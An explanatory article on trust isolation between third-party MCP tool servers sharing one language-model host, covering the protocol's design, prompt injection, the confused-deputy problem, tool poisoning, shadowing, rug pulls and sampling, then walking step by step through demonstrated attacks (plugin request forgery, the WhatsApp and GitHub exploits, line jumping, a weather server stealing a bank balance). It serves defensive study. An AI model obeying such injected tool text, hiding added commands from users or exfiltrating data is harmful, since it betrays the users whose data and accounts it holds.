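# Trust isolation between third-party tool servers that share one language model host

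## How one language model comes to use several tool servers

A large language model reads and produces text. It cannot fetch a forecast, open a file or send a message by itself, so developers build an application around it that can. They often get these abilities from outside suppliers instead of writing each one themselves. A tool server is a program or online service that supplies such abilities. One application can connect to many tool servers at once, from unrelated suppliers. Trust isolation means that damage from a hostile or faulty server does not spread to the data and powers that the user gave to the others.

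The common standard for such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released as open source on 25 November 2024 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). By December 2025, ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. That month Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, but the project's maintainers still decide what goes into it. Developers downloaded its software libraries more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor count of people because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. *Detecting Shadow AI*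 (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a better measure for developers, from a security vendor that examined almost 10,000 development environments and found that 50.8% of the developers there had installed at least one MCP server.

### Host, client, server and context window

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, holds the conversation and connects to the tool servers. The host contains a separate client for each server, and each client handles only that server's connection. This follows a design principle in the Model Context Protocol specification that no server should be able to inspect another. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi observe in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) that many people say "client" when they mean the whole application. The distinction matters here because the clients keep the servers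 apart, while the host combines the servers' output.

A server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's machine. Canale and Soulis point out that this program runs with the permissions of the user's account. A remote server runs on the supplier's machines and usually serves many users.

The context window is the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. It contains the host's own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The host decides how to assemble this text. According to the official overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the protocol covers only the exchange of context and leaves its management to the application. The standard therefore does not govern the context window, the only place where text from every server is combined.

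### One request, step by step

A user might connect three servers from three suppliers. The weather server is a remote service from a small forecasting company, with one tool, get_weather. The mail server comes from her mail provider and offers search_mail and send_mail, using a credential for her mailbox. The file server is a free program that runs on her laptop, and its read_file tool can open anything in her documents folder. This kind of combination is ordinary. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) describes ChatGPT preparing a user for a meeting by calling a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

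A user asks the assistant to check the weather forecast for New York and email it to a friend, along with the packing list from her trip file.

1. Before she types anything, each client has sent its server a request for a list of tools. The response gives every tool a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. A tool called get_weather happens to be the standing example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for this part of the protocol. Its description is a single line about getting current weather for a location, and its one required argument, the location, is a string of text.
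2. The host merges the lists into one registry and gives it to the model. The sample code in the official overview does this with a short loop that appends each server's tools to a single list. (A host with very many servers can load descriptions as the need arises.)
3. The model reads the descriptions and the request, and writes a call: get_weather, with New York as the location. This is still only text, and nothing has happened in the world yet.
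4. The host intercepts the call, looks up which client has a tool of that name, and sends the call to that client's server. The weather server receives the tool name, the argument and some technical data about the host. It does not receive the user's message or the other servers' tools.
5. The server returns its result, in the specification's example a temperature of 72°F with some cloud. The host adds this to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text.

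The cycle then repeats with a call to read_file, which brings the packing list into the context. The model composes a message from the list and the forecast and sends it with a call to send_mail. The weather server and the file server never communicate directly with the mail server, but their text reaches it because the model copies that text from the context into the arguments of the send_mail call.

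Majeed and colleagues stress that the model chooses which tools to call, and when, while the application is running, whereas in ordinary software a programmer decides which library functions run and when. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The list of tools can also change mid-conversation. A server may notify the host of a change, and the host then typically fetches the new list and updates the tools available to the model.

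### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The Record gives a simple example without tools, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate, and the model treats the line as a command instead of part of the document.

The same trick can do more when the model has tools. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her new mail, and one message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph telling the assistant to open a particular file and mail its contents to an outside address. The mail server returns the whole message, as it should. If the model follows the instructions, it writes a call to read_file and then one to send_mail, and the host routes both as it would any others. The attack doesn't require the stranger to break any software or steal a password.

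The weather company could do the same by putting such a paragraph in a forecast or in the description of get_weather, which in most set-ups is in the context from the start, even if nobody asks about the weather. It would not need the mail server to get the data out. The location argument accepts any string, so if the model fills it with a passage from the user's file, the call sends that passage to the weather company's machines. The specification advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent this kind of leak, whether malicious or accidental.

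A model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from text supplied by a tool, because it receives both in one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hosts mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's parts more weight. But the markers are part of the same input, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes training, detection and labelling as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in.

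The title refers to an older attack, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. But a language model receives its instructions and any outside text through the same channel.

Tool use makes the problem harder still because much of what a server sends is supposed to steer the model. A tool description explains what the tool does and when to use it. When a call fails, hosts should pass the error message to the model so that it can correct the call and retry; the specification's example is an error saying that a departure date is in the past. A server that keeps a shopping basket returns an identifier that the model has to copy into later calls. A filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would therefore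 break legitimate tools along with hostile ones. "Give dates in this format" and "include the packing list in the location" are both instructions, and they differ only in whether the user would want the model to comply, which often only the user knows.

Models do not necessarily obey every such text. Detection and training can lower the rate at which they do, and later tests measure by how much. But ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's technical director, who thinks it very possible that no one will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

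### The confused deputy

In the example of the stranger's message, the file server and the mail server each received a well-formed call from the host that the user had authorised, and the mail server's call carried a valid credential. Neither server therefore had grounds to refuse the call it received.

Security engineers call the host in this situation a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. The stranger cannot open files on the user's laptop. The weather company cannot read her mailbox, and its server has no connection through which to request access. The host can do both because she allowed it to, and it carries out any call the model writes unless it has its own check.

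In conventional software, the known fix is to make each request carry the authority of whoever originated it and have the deputy check that authority before acting. With a model there is little to check, because a call to send_mail consists of a tool name and some arguments. The model computes the call from all the text in its context together, and the call does not record whether the user's request or a sentence in a forecast led to it. The NCSC therefore recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

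Nobody can therefore judge how dangerous a server is by inspecting that server alone. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains this using what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three is open to data theft. The mail server in the example provides all three by itself. The weather server has no private data, and the file server's read_file tool can't send anything to the internet, so each looks fairly harmless. But a model connected to both has all three, because the file server provides the user's documents and the weather server provides a stranger's text and an argument field whose contents go to the stranger's machines. The post concludes that the risk belongs to the session and not to any single server in it.

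### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this threat model controls one tool server, or only some of the content it returns, but not the host or the model. The other servers are honest. The attacker therefore cannot see the context window, has no credentials for the other servers, and can influence the model only through text that arrives through the one server. The attack succeeds if it extracts data that belongs to another server, triggers a call to another server that the user did not want, or changes how the model uses another server's tools. The threat model excludes a mail provider snooping on mail it already stores, which is an older problem that does not require a language model.

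An attacker can get into this position in more than one way, and the powers that come with it differ.

| | Malicious from the start | Compromised later | Honest, but relaying hostile content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The attacker's | The supplier's at approval, then open to change by the attacker | The supplier's |
| Results | The attacker's | The attacker's after the takeover | Genuine, with the attacker's text inside |
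| Arguments sent to the server | The attacker reads them | The attacker reads them after the takeover | The attacker normally does not see them |
| Code that the server runs | The attacker's | The attacker's after the takeover | The supplier's |

The weather server could fit any of the three columns. Someone may have published it to lure victims. Or the forecasting company may have been honest when the user connected the server, but has since sold the service to a new owner or lost its publishing password to an intruder. A remote server can change in this way overnight, without any update on her laptop. According to the March post, most hosts treat installing a server as trusting it and draw no finer distinctions, so the user's decision on the first day still applies after the server changes.

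A compromised local server is more dangerous than a compromised remote one in one respect. If an attacker controlled the file server, its code could read anything her account can read without first manipulating the model, unless the operating system or a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach) restricted it.

An attack leaves much less evidence when an honest server passes on the hostile content. The March post describes how researchers built such an attack from a calendar event, an ordinary calendar server and a tool that runs code. The calendar server only returned an event that was in the calendar. This kind of attacker cannot read the arguments sent to the server, so stealing data requires another tool that can send it out, which in the user's case would be send_mail. But checking the supplier's identity, the program's signature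 and the tool descriptions would not reveal the attack, because all of them are genuine.

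## What the protocol separates and what it leaves shared

The protocol's designers planned for servers that have no reason to trust each other. One of the four design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, a page of the revision dated 28 July 2026, is that servers should not "be able to read the whole conversation, nor 'see into' other servers". The host keeps the full conversation and controls any interaction between servers, and each server receives only the information it needs. The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already stated the principle in the same words.

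The isolation principle is a statement of intent, not a rule, because its "should" is in lower case. The specification follows the internet standards convention of using MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options, and according to the Model Context Protocol overview, these meanings apply only when the words are in capitals. The overview's line that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool also has a lower-case "must", and the page on tools makes it a recommendation, with a capitalized SHOULD.

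The principle also covers only what servers can read. It keeps the weather company from reading the mailbox, but it does not limit the text that the weather server adds to the context window.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Isolation between two servers, A and B, requires both integrity and confidentiality. Unless the user asks for it, what A sends should not change the calls made to B (integrity), and B's data should not reach A (confidentiality). Suppose A is a weather server. A forecast that makes the assistant email a stranger breaks integrity, with the mail server as B. If a packing list from the file server appears in the location argument of get_weather, that breaks confidentiality, with the file server as B.

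Separate connections secure neither integrity nor confidentiality. Let u be everything the user has typed, a the text that server A has supplied, and b the text that server B has supplied. The model's next call is some function f(u, a, b). If the call goes to B, integrity requires that replacing a with harmless text would not change the call, except where u asked for a to be used. If the call goes to A, confidentiality requires the same of b. Separate clients prevent A and B from exchanging messages, but they don't constrain f, which takes both texts as input.

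*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protocol's security, describes many implementations as keeping context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

The exception for what the user asked is the hard part. In the packing-list request, the forecast should change the call to send_mail, because the friend is supposed to receive the forecast. A host that blocked every flow between servers would have both properties but could not do the task.

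### The channels between servers

Tool descriptions are the earliest channel, normally reaching the model before the user types anything. Nothing prevents the description of get_weather from containing a sentence about send_mail, such as an instruction to copy every message to another address. Security researchers call this kind of injection tool poisoning. They call it shadowing when, as here, text from one server changes how the model uses another server's tools.

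The specification restricts the length and characters of a tool's name, but it defines the description only as a human-readable account of what the tool does. The schema for a tool's arguments has its own description fields, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, lists them as a separate hiding place. Hosts SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, but the page on tools has no rule that they show the user the full descriptions. The overview advises treating descriptions as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but it doesn't explain how a host can do this when the model has to read the description to use the tool.

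Tool results can contain anything the server or its sources put in them. Servers MUST sanitise their outputs, but this doesn't help when the server is the attacker. Hosts SHOULD validate results before the model reads them, and SHOULD check them against the server's output schema if it has published one. Schema checks catch malformed results but not malicious content in a valid format. A numeric temperature field can't hold an instruction, but a free-text conditions field accepts both "partly cloudy" and an order to search the mailbox, and the specification has no test for telling them apart.

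A name collision can break both properties without any injected instruction. Suppose the weather server adds its own tool called search_mail. If the host looks up that name and finds the wrong tool, it sends the user's search terms to the weather company and gives the model the company's answer as if it came from her mailbox. The protocol's November 2025 revision recommended only that names be unique within one server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the protocol's July 2026 page, a host that combines several servers SHOULD also be able to tell such tools apart, for example by a prefix that identifies the server.

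A host can prefix each tool's name with a server label from its own settings. This is safer than using the name each server gives itself, which the Model Context Protocol base specification describes as unverified and advises against relying on for security decisions. The prefix only ensures that a call goes to the server whose tool the model chose. The model still chooses between two mail-search tools by reading their descriptions, even when an attacker wrote one of them.

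A server can change its tool list after the user has approved it, and a hostile change of this kind is called a rug pull. A server that supports change notices SHOULD send one to subscribed hosts. The page on tools does not require a host to compare the new definitions with the old ones or to ask the user again. A server must not vary its list between connections, but it may vary the list according to the credentials in the request. A security researcher who inspects the server from another account may therefore see a different list from the one the user's host receives.

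A server can also change what a tool does without changing its definition, so it has no change to announce. Signing or pinning the definition would expose an edited description, but not edited code behind the same description. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* set up the project's security group in June 2026 and put changes made after approval within the group's remit. It leaves open whether to treat those changes as new versions, reasons to ask for approval again, or security events.

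The last channel, sampling, reverses the usual direction by letting a server request output from the host's model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the server responds to a tool call with its own prompt and may add a system prompt and tool definitions. The host runs the model on this prompt, then repeats the tool call with the model's output included.

A server can set the request's includeContext field to allServers to ask the host to include context from every connected server. A host that complied could send the weather company text based on the user's mail, which the isolation principle is meant to prevent. The host MAY ignore the field, and the page gives the risk of sharing sensitive information as a reason to do so. A human SHOULD be able to refuse each request, and the interface SHOULD let her read and edit the prompt first, but the specification requires neither.

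### The arithmetic of a shared context

When servers share a context, the safety of each depends on all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a user has ten servers, each with an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With perfect isolation, the user's mail would be at risk only if the mail server itself were compromised, a 2% chance. In a shared context, compromising any of the ten gives an attacker a possible route to the mail.

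Ten servers also form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. Order matters because a weather server steering how the mail server is used is a different failure from the reverse.

| Servers connected | Chance that at least one is compromised | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 3 | 6% | 6 |
| 10 | 18% | 90 |
| 20 | 33% | 380 |

The risk at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of servers, while the number of pairs of servers grows roughly with the square of that number. A user with ten servers makes ten decisions about what to install, but would have to make 90 to control which server may influence which.

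The 2% is illustrative, and the servers' risks are probably not independent. Servers often share software libraries, so one poisoned library could compromise several at once. If each server's chance of compromise stayed at 2%, this overlap would make the user less likely to have any compromised server but more likely to have several. The 18% is the chance that at least one server is compromised, not that an attack succeeds, because the model may ignore the hostile text. Controlled tests measure how often it does.

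### What the July 2026 revision changed

The largest change in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* is the removal of sessions. A client and a server used to open a session with a handshake, and on remote connections each request could carry a session identifier in a header. Now every request carries all the information the server needs to process it. The benefit is mostly operational. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in its summary of the release candidate that a remote server can now run behind an ordinary load balancer, without extra machinery to send each client back to the same machine.

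A protocol session linked one client to one server and was separate from the conversation, so removing it does not separate anything inside the context window. Removing it also puts more in the window, because a server that keeps state between calls now relies on a handle, like the shopping basket's identifier, that passes through the model. The old session header never reached the model, but the handle does, so text from another server could lead the model to disclose it. If the server has its users log in, it should check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller. Without a login, anyone who holds the handle can use it.

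The revision also recommends that hosts not tie a local server process's lifetime to a single conversation. One process may then handle requests from several conversations and, if compromised, can collect the arguments from all of them. A host that started a new process for each conversation, as a simple form of isolation, would go against this advice.

The maintainers deprecated sampling, which will eventually close the most direct channel. New software should not adopt it, but it remains in the specification for at least twelve months, and the Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a revision that could remove it. Until then, sampling requests still work. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for developers who use the official Python library, they now arrive inside a tool's result and reach the same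 client code as before. The revision that deprecated sampling keeps elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information.

The stricter authorization rules protect credentials. A remote tool server usually relies on an authorization server, a login service that issues access tokens, so a host with many tool servers may deal with many login services. A hostile login service could try to obtain a code or credential that belongs to another. When a response names its issuer, the client MUST now compare that name with the issuer it has on record before exchanging the code for a token. The client also MUST NOT reuse one login service's client credentials with another. Login services SHOULD name the issuer but are not required to, although the Agentic AI Foundation expects a later revision to make this mandatory.

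Ordinary code can enforce these rules, which make it harder for A to obtain B's credentials. They have no effect when A's text prompts the host to call B and the host uses B's credentials correctly. They also apply only to HTTP connections; a local server that communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment.

### Tool annotations and the lethal trifecta

A host could be more careful with risky combinations of tools if it knew what each tool does. Tool annotations, part of the protocol since March 2025, provide four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. Each hint defaults to its riskiest value, so a tool without annotations is treated as destructive and able to reach outside parties. In the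 typical use described in the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, a host may skip the confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted server and show a warning before a destructive call.

Each server writes its own annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The reviewers compromised by making every annotation a hint that clients MUST treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each host decides which servers to trust.

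The maintainers concede the critics' point, acknowledging in their post that a server can claim to be read-only and delete the user's files anyway. In their view, annotations can inform a host's policy, but any guarantee has to come from controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

Even an accurate read-only label can mislead a host, because a tool can steal data without modifying anything. The get_weather tool changes nothing, so its supplier can truthfully mark it as read-only. A host might then run it without asking the user, even when the location argument contains a line from the user's file.

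Guarding against the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and an outward channel) requires labels other than the four hints. None of the hints marks private data, and the open-world hint doesn't distinguish untrusted content from outward channels. The post quotes a commenter on Simon Willison's newsletter who proposed that tools carry a separate label for each of the three, and that hosts prevent all three from occurring together in a tainted run, meaning one that untrusted content has entered.

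In the running example, the host's own code would record that a forecast had come in from outside and that read_file had opened a private document. It would then block, or ask about, any call that could send data out, including another call to get_weather. Only the host could keep this record, because no server has access to what the others supply.

If the labels were right, such a rule would stop much data theft without anyone having to judge whether a text is hostile. It would also stop the packing-list request, in which the user wants to combine a private file, an outside forecast and an outgoing message. The host would have to ask her to confirm, and the March post reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction. The weather company would still write the labels for get_weather unless someone else took over.

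Five proposals for new annotations or similar features were open in March 2026. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the one on trust and sensitivity labels after finding gaps while running the protocol in production. That proposal was still a draft when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* appeared in April. The charter set up a group that can only make recommendations.

One question before that group is whether annotations should go on results as well as on tool definitions. This matters for the mail server because one call to search_mail may return the user's own notes and the next a stranger's message, and a fixed label on the tool would be the same for both.

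### Whose job isolation is

The argument for the present design is that it is meant to let users combine servers. The list of principles that includes isolation also calls for servers that are extremely easy to build and combine seamlessly, with the host handling the complex work. Because a protocol governs only messages, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level," according to the overview, which says implementors should build consent and access controls.

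The host is also well placed to do this because every call passes through it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences against 49 attacks belong, considers the host a uniquely effective place to check the model's output.

Critics reply that hosts have been given the duty without a standard way to carry it out. Metere (2026) writes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that the protocol standardises messages "but not trust". A host reads each server's own list of its tools, but has no standard notion of which servers it may use or how sensitive the data may be. Metere has an interest here because he is proposing an extension that grew out of work on his company's own agent. But Gaire and colleagues also found, in a survey of the field, that many vendors leave hardening to integrators or end users.

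In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) test how much a server's developer can do about this. They start from the *MCP Top 10*, a beta list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. For each risk, they ask whether a unit test can prove that a control works and whether an attacker can bypass the control without exploiting a bug. They use the answers to decide how far to trust the control, and they assign a risk to the protocol layer when neither a server nor a gateway can act on its cause.

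| Where the main control belongs | Risks on the OWASP list | Confidence in the control |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Exposed secrets, scope creep, weak authentication | High |
| The server | Supply-chain tampering, command injection | Medium |
| A gateway that oversees several servers | Missing audit logs, unauthorised servers | Medium |
| The protocol | Tool poisoning, prompt injection, context injection and over-sharing | Low |

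Krakauer and Schaad call prompt injection "intent flow subversion." The risks in the bottom row are the ones that let one server reach another.

The case study was a company's file-transfer server. Its developers tried to restore the distinction between data and instructions by wrapping content in markers that recorded its source. This failed because the protocol neither carries nor recognises such markers. The shared context also hindered efforts to isolate sessions, and the developers gave up masking sensitive fields because it would have removed functions that users needed.

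The study covers a single case, observed from inside the project, and doesn't measure attack rates. Krakauer and Schaad also left out hosts, so the "architectural ceiling" they report is a limit on what servers can do, and a host might still get past it.

Existing defences do little to fill the gap at the host. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 defences with their own set of 49 attacks and judged that 11 could in principle counter tool poisoning, but that none covered an attack that hijacks the host's control flow. They did not test whether the defences work.

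Researchers also disagree on who should act. Krakauer and Schaad assign responsibility for tool poisoning to the protocol, while Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign it to the registries that distribute servers. Shen and colleagues call for tool definitions to be validated and sanitised, and for context isolation in the host to address chains of individually harmless tools.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A standard cannot make a host isolate anything, but it could carry labels for origin and sensitivity, give each tool an identity that holds across servers, and define which changes need fresh approval. Labels would help only if the host's code acted on them before sending a call, because the model would process them as more text. The Model Context Protocol security group's June 2026 agenda included several open items with no named person in charge, including changes after approval,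 tool identity across servers, and whether a server's declarations are hints or contracts.

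## Demonstrated attacks and reported incidents

Researchers have repeatedly used text from one server to make a model misuse another server, in demonstrations on their own accounts. The earliest of these demonstrations predate MCP. The attacks that harmed real users were simpler and mostly relied on malware or a fault inside one server.

### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Much like a remote tool server today, a plugin was an outside company's web service with a description that the model used to decide when to call it. All the plugins a user enabled ran in the same conversation, as Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner observed in *LLM Platform Security* (2023).

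Security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through Expedia's plugin, although the user had only asked it to open the page. An unwanted flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with more authority and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email once the user authorised it. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace the Red, explains the attack step by step.

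1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and ChatGPT fetches it through a browsing plugin called WebPilot.
3. The model follows the instructions and calls Zapier's plugin to get the latest email.
4. It summarises the email in 20 words and writes the summary into a web address on the attacker's site.
5. It calls WebPilot again to open that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

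WebPilot and Zapier were legitimate services. Simon Willison, who linked to the demonstration on 19 May 2023 in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working example he had seen of a plugin attack that extracted private data. A journalist then repeated the flight-search attack for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He added an instruction to the end of a copied article and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then planned a trip to Hawaii without asking his permission.

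Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send commands to another site. He pointed out in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* that the plugin version also endangers operations that only read data, because ChatGPT has several ways to pass on what it has read.

Zapier responded by requiring authenticated confirmation from the user. A plain confirmation link would not have been enough, because injected text could have told ChatGPT to open it. OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin, which Rehberger had also exploited, and added guidance on user confirmation that he discusses in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*. These fixes covered individual plugins, and Rehberger still called for protection in the platform.

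Iqbal and colleagues examined the whole plugin store, collecting 268 plugins on 6 June 2023. They read the plugins' descriptions and interface specifications and tested the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. A plugin called AMZPRO, which helps sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction to always reply in English. When a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin.

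Other plugins took requests away from competitors. Expedia's description instructed the model to use Expedia for every travel question. When Expedia, Trip.com and Klook were enabled, ChatGPT sent travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin the user preferred. In another test, the user asked to shop through the Tira plugin, but ChatGPT called Jio, a different company's plugin that also offered Tira's goods. Iqbal and colleagues counted 12 plugins that could take requests meant for another plugin and 14 that could take all requests on a topic.

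They did not accuse these companies of attacking anyone. The behaviour could have come from bugs, careless wording or the design of the platform, and OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to it. But these were released products, and Expedia's case shows that an eager sales pitch in one supplier's tool description can displace another supplier's service without any hidden instruction or criminal intent.

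### A hostile server beside a trusted WhatsApp server

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for AI agents, demonstrated the same weakness in MCP in April 2025. In its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user connects Cursor or Claude Desktop to a WhatsApp server she trusts, which can list her chats and send messages. She also connects a server that offers a random fact of the day, which the attacker controls.

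1. When the fact server first starts, its tool has a harmless one-line description, and the user approves it.
2. When it starts again, it supplies a different description for the same tool. Some hosts showed users the original description, but they gave no notice of the change.
3. The new description contains a false story about how WhatsApp works. Messages supposedly have to go through a relay number, with the user's recent chats attached as proof of identity. The number is the attacker's.
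4. The user asks the assistant to send a message. The model calls the real WhatsApp server's send_message tool, but with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chats added to the text.

The host never calls the fact server's tool, so this attack is a case of shadowing, made possible by a rug pull. The chats don't pass through the fact server either, because WhatsApp delivers them to the attacker as an ordinary message. A host that checked only what it sent to the untrusted server would therefore find nothing wrong. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't protect the chats, because the attacker is the recipient.

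Cursor and Claude Desktop both asked the user to confirm the call to send_message. The dialog showed a bare phone number, which many people would not recognise as wrong, and a message that seemed to contain only the word "Hi". The user approved the call, but she could not easily see the stolen chats, which came after a long run of spaces on the same line. She would have had to scroll right to find them, and Cursor's interface often hid the scroll bar.

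Invariant Labs argued that sandboxing the hostile server would make no difference, because the server's code only returned text. That argument holds for this attack, but the claim that the attack took the user's entire WhatsApp history needs qualifying, because the model could send only chats that an earlier call had loaded into its context window.

In a second experiment, the attacker used no hostile server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which the trusted server returned along with her other chats. The original text did not work, so Invariant Labs made the message imitate the end of a chat record, and the text after that point seemed to come from outside the chat list. The assistant then leaked information about the user's contacts. Invariant Labs found this version somewhat harder and suspected that models give less weight to tool results than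 to tool descriptions. If so, a hostile server has more influence over the model than a stranger whose text an honest server relays.

### Line jumping

In *Jumping the line*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits uses that name for an attack in which a server acts on the model before anyone calls one of its tools. The user's approval of a call therefore comes too late to stop the attack, which others call tool poisoning.

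Trail of Bits tested a tool description that claims the user's computer runs an obscure relative of Linux, on which every command needs a special prefix. The prefix actually changes the permissions on the user's home directory so that other accounts on the machine can read and write its files. The description includes an official-sounding justification and an instruction not to mention the prefix to the user. Trail of Bits reported that the hosts and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the description's instructions when they used other servers' tools.

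This attack works by adding something harmful to a command the user wanted. Coding assistants often let users approve commands automatically, and then nobody sees the addition. If the host requires approval for each command, the user may still not know enough to object, since people tend to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of. Trail of Bits describes the model as a relay between servers that the protocol had separated.

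A tool description can also contain malicious instructions that take effect only after a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that tells the model to wait for a common phrase such as "thank you" and then forward the whole conversation to the attacker. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only when the conversation contains something valuable, such as an access key. Such an attack is harder to catch in a short test because the server's tools work normally until the trigger appears.

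Neither post gives a count of trials or a success rate. They establish that particular hosts and models complied in early 2025.

### Trivial Trojans: a weather server and a bank balance

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) built almost exactly the hostile weather service of the running example. They added fewer than 25 lines to the weather server in the official MCP tutorial. The additions were a tool called send_research_data, which posts whatever it receives to a free public web address, and a prompt template, which is a ready-made request that a server offers and the user can select. The template contained a request for personalised weather advice and presented the bank balance as a way to tell whether the user could afford a taxi in the rain.

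One of the researchers played the user and connected Claude Desktop to the weather server and to a separate server for his own account at Monzo, a British bank.

1. He selected the weather server's template, and its text entered the context window.
2. The model found a tool for checking account balances among the bank server's tools.
3. It wrote a call to that tool. The host sent the call to the bank server, which had a valid access token and returned the balance, £1,469.36.
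4. The model wrote a call to send_research_data with the balance, the user's location and the time.
5. The host sent this call to the weather server, which posted the data to the public address, where the researchers could read it.

The weather server never contacted the bank server and never held the bank token. The host acted as the confused deputy.

Claude Desktop asked for permission before each tool call, including the request for the balance and the final transmission. The user approved every call and saw a normal weather report in the conversation. Croce and South assumed that an ordinary victim would also approve, because each step fitted the story of personalised advice, but they did not test this on anyone else. A suspicious user would have had two good opportunities to stop the attack, first when a question about the weather led to a request for a bank balance, and again when the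 weather service tried to send "research data".

The attack also requires more of the victim than the WhatsApp attack, in which the hostile text entered the context without her selecting it. Here she must have a bank server installed, choose the attacker's template and still have a valid login. A Monzo login expires after 30 hours. Croce and South nevertheless conclude that installing any server gives it access to all the other servers' data through the assistant. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a server can prompt the model for that data and an inattentive user may allow it.

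What the experiment does show convincingly is how little skill the attack takes. Setting it up took less than two hours and cost nothing.

### One trusted server, several levels of trust

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official tool server (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The company placed instructions in an "issue", a problem report that anyone can file on a public software repository. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the instructions, fetched information from private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

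The repositories and the user account were set up for the demonstration, so nobody lost real data. A single server supplied the hostile issue, the private data and the public outlet, so the attack did not involve one server affecting another. Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server" but states that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot fix it. The server did what the user's credential allowed. Even perfect isolation between servers would not have stopped the attack, because the boundary that failed was between public and private repositories accessible with the same credential.

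An attacker can also use a trusted server to leak data from elsewhere. Embrace the Red's *Security Advisory* describes this problem in a Slack server that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. Slack visits links in messages to build previews. If injected text makes the model post a link with private data in its URL, Slack's visit sends that data to the site's owner, even if the message was posted in a private channel. In the demonstration, the data was a message from another Slack channel, but according to the advisory it could equally have come from another MCP server.

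### Incidents in 2025

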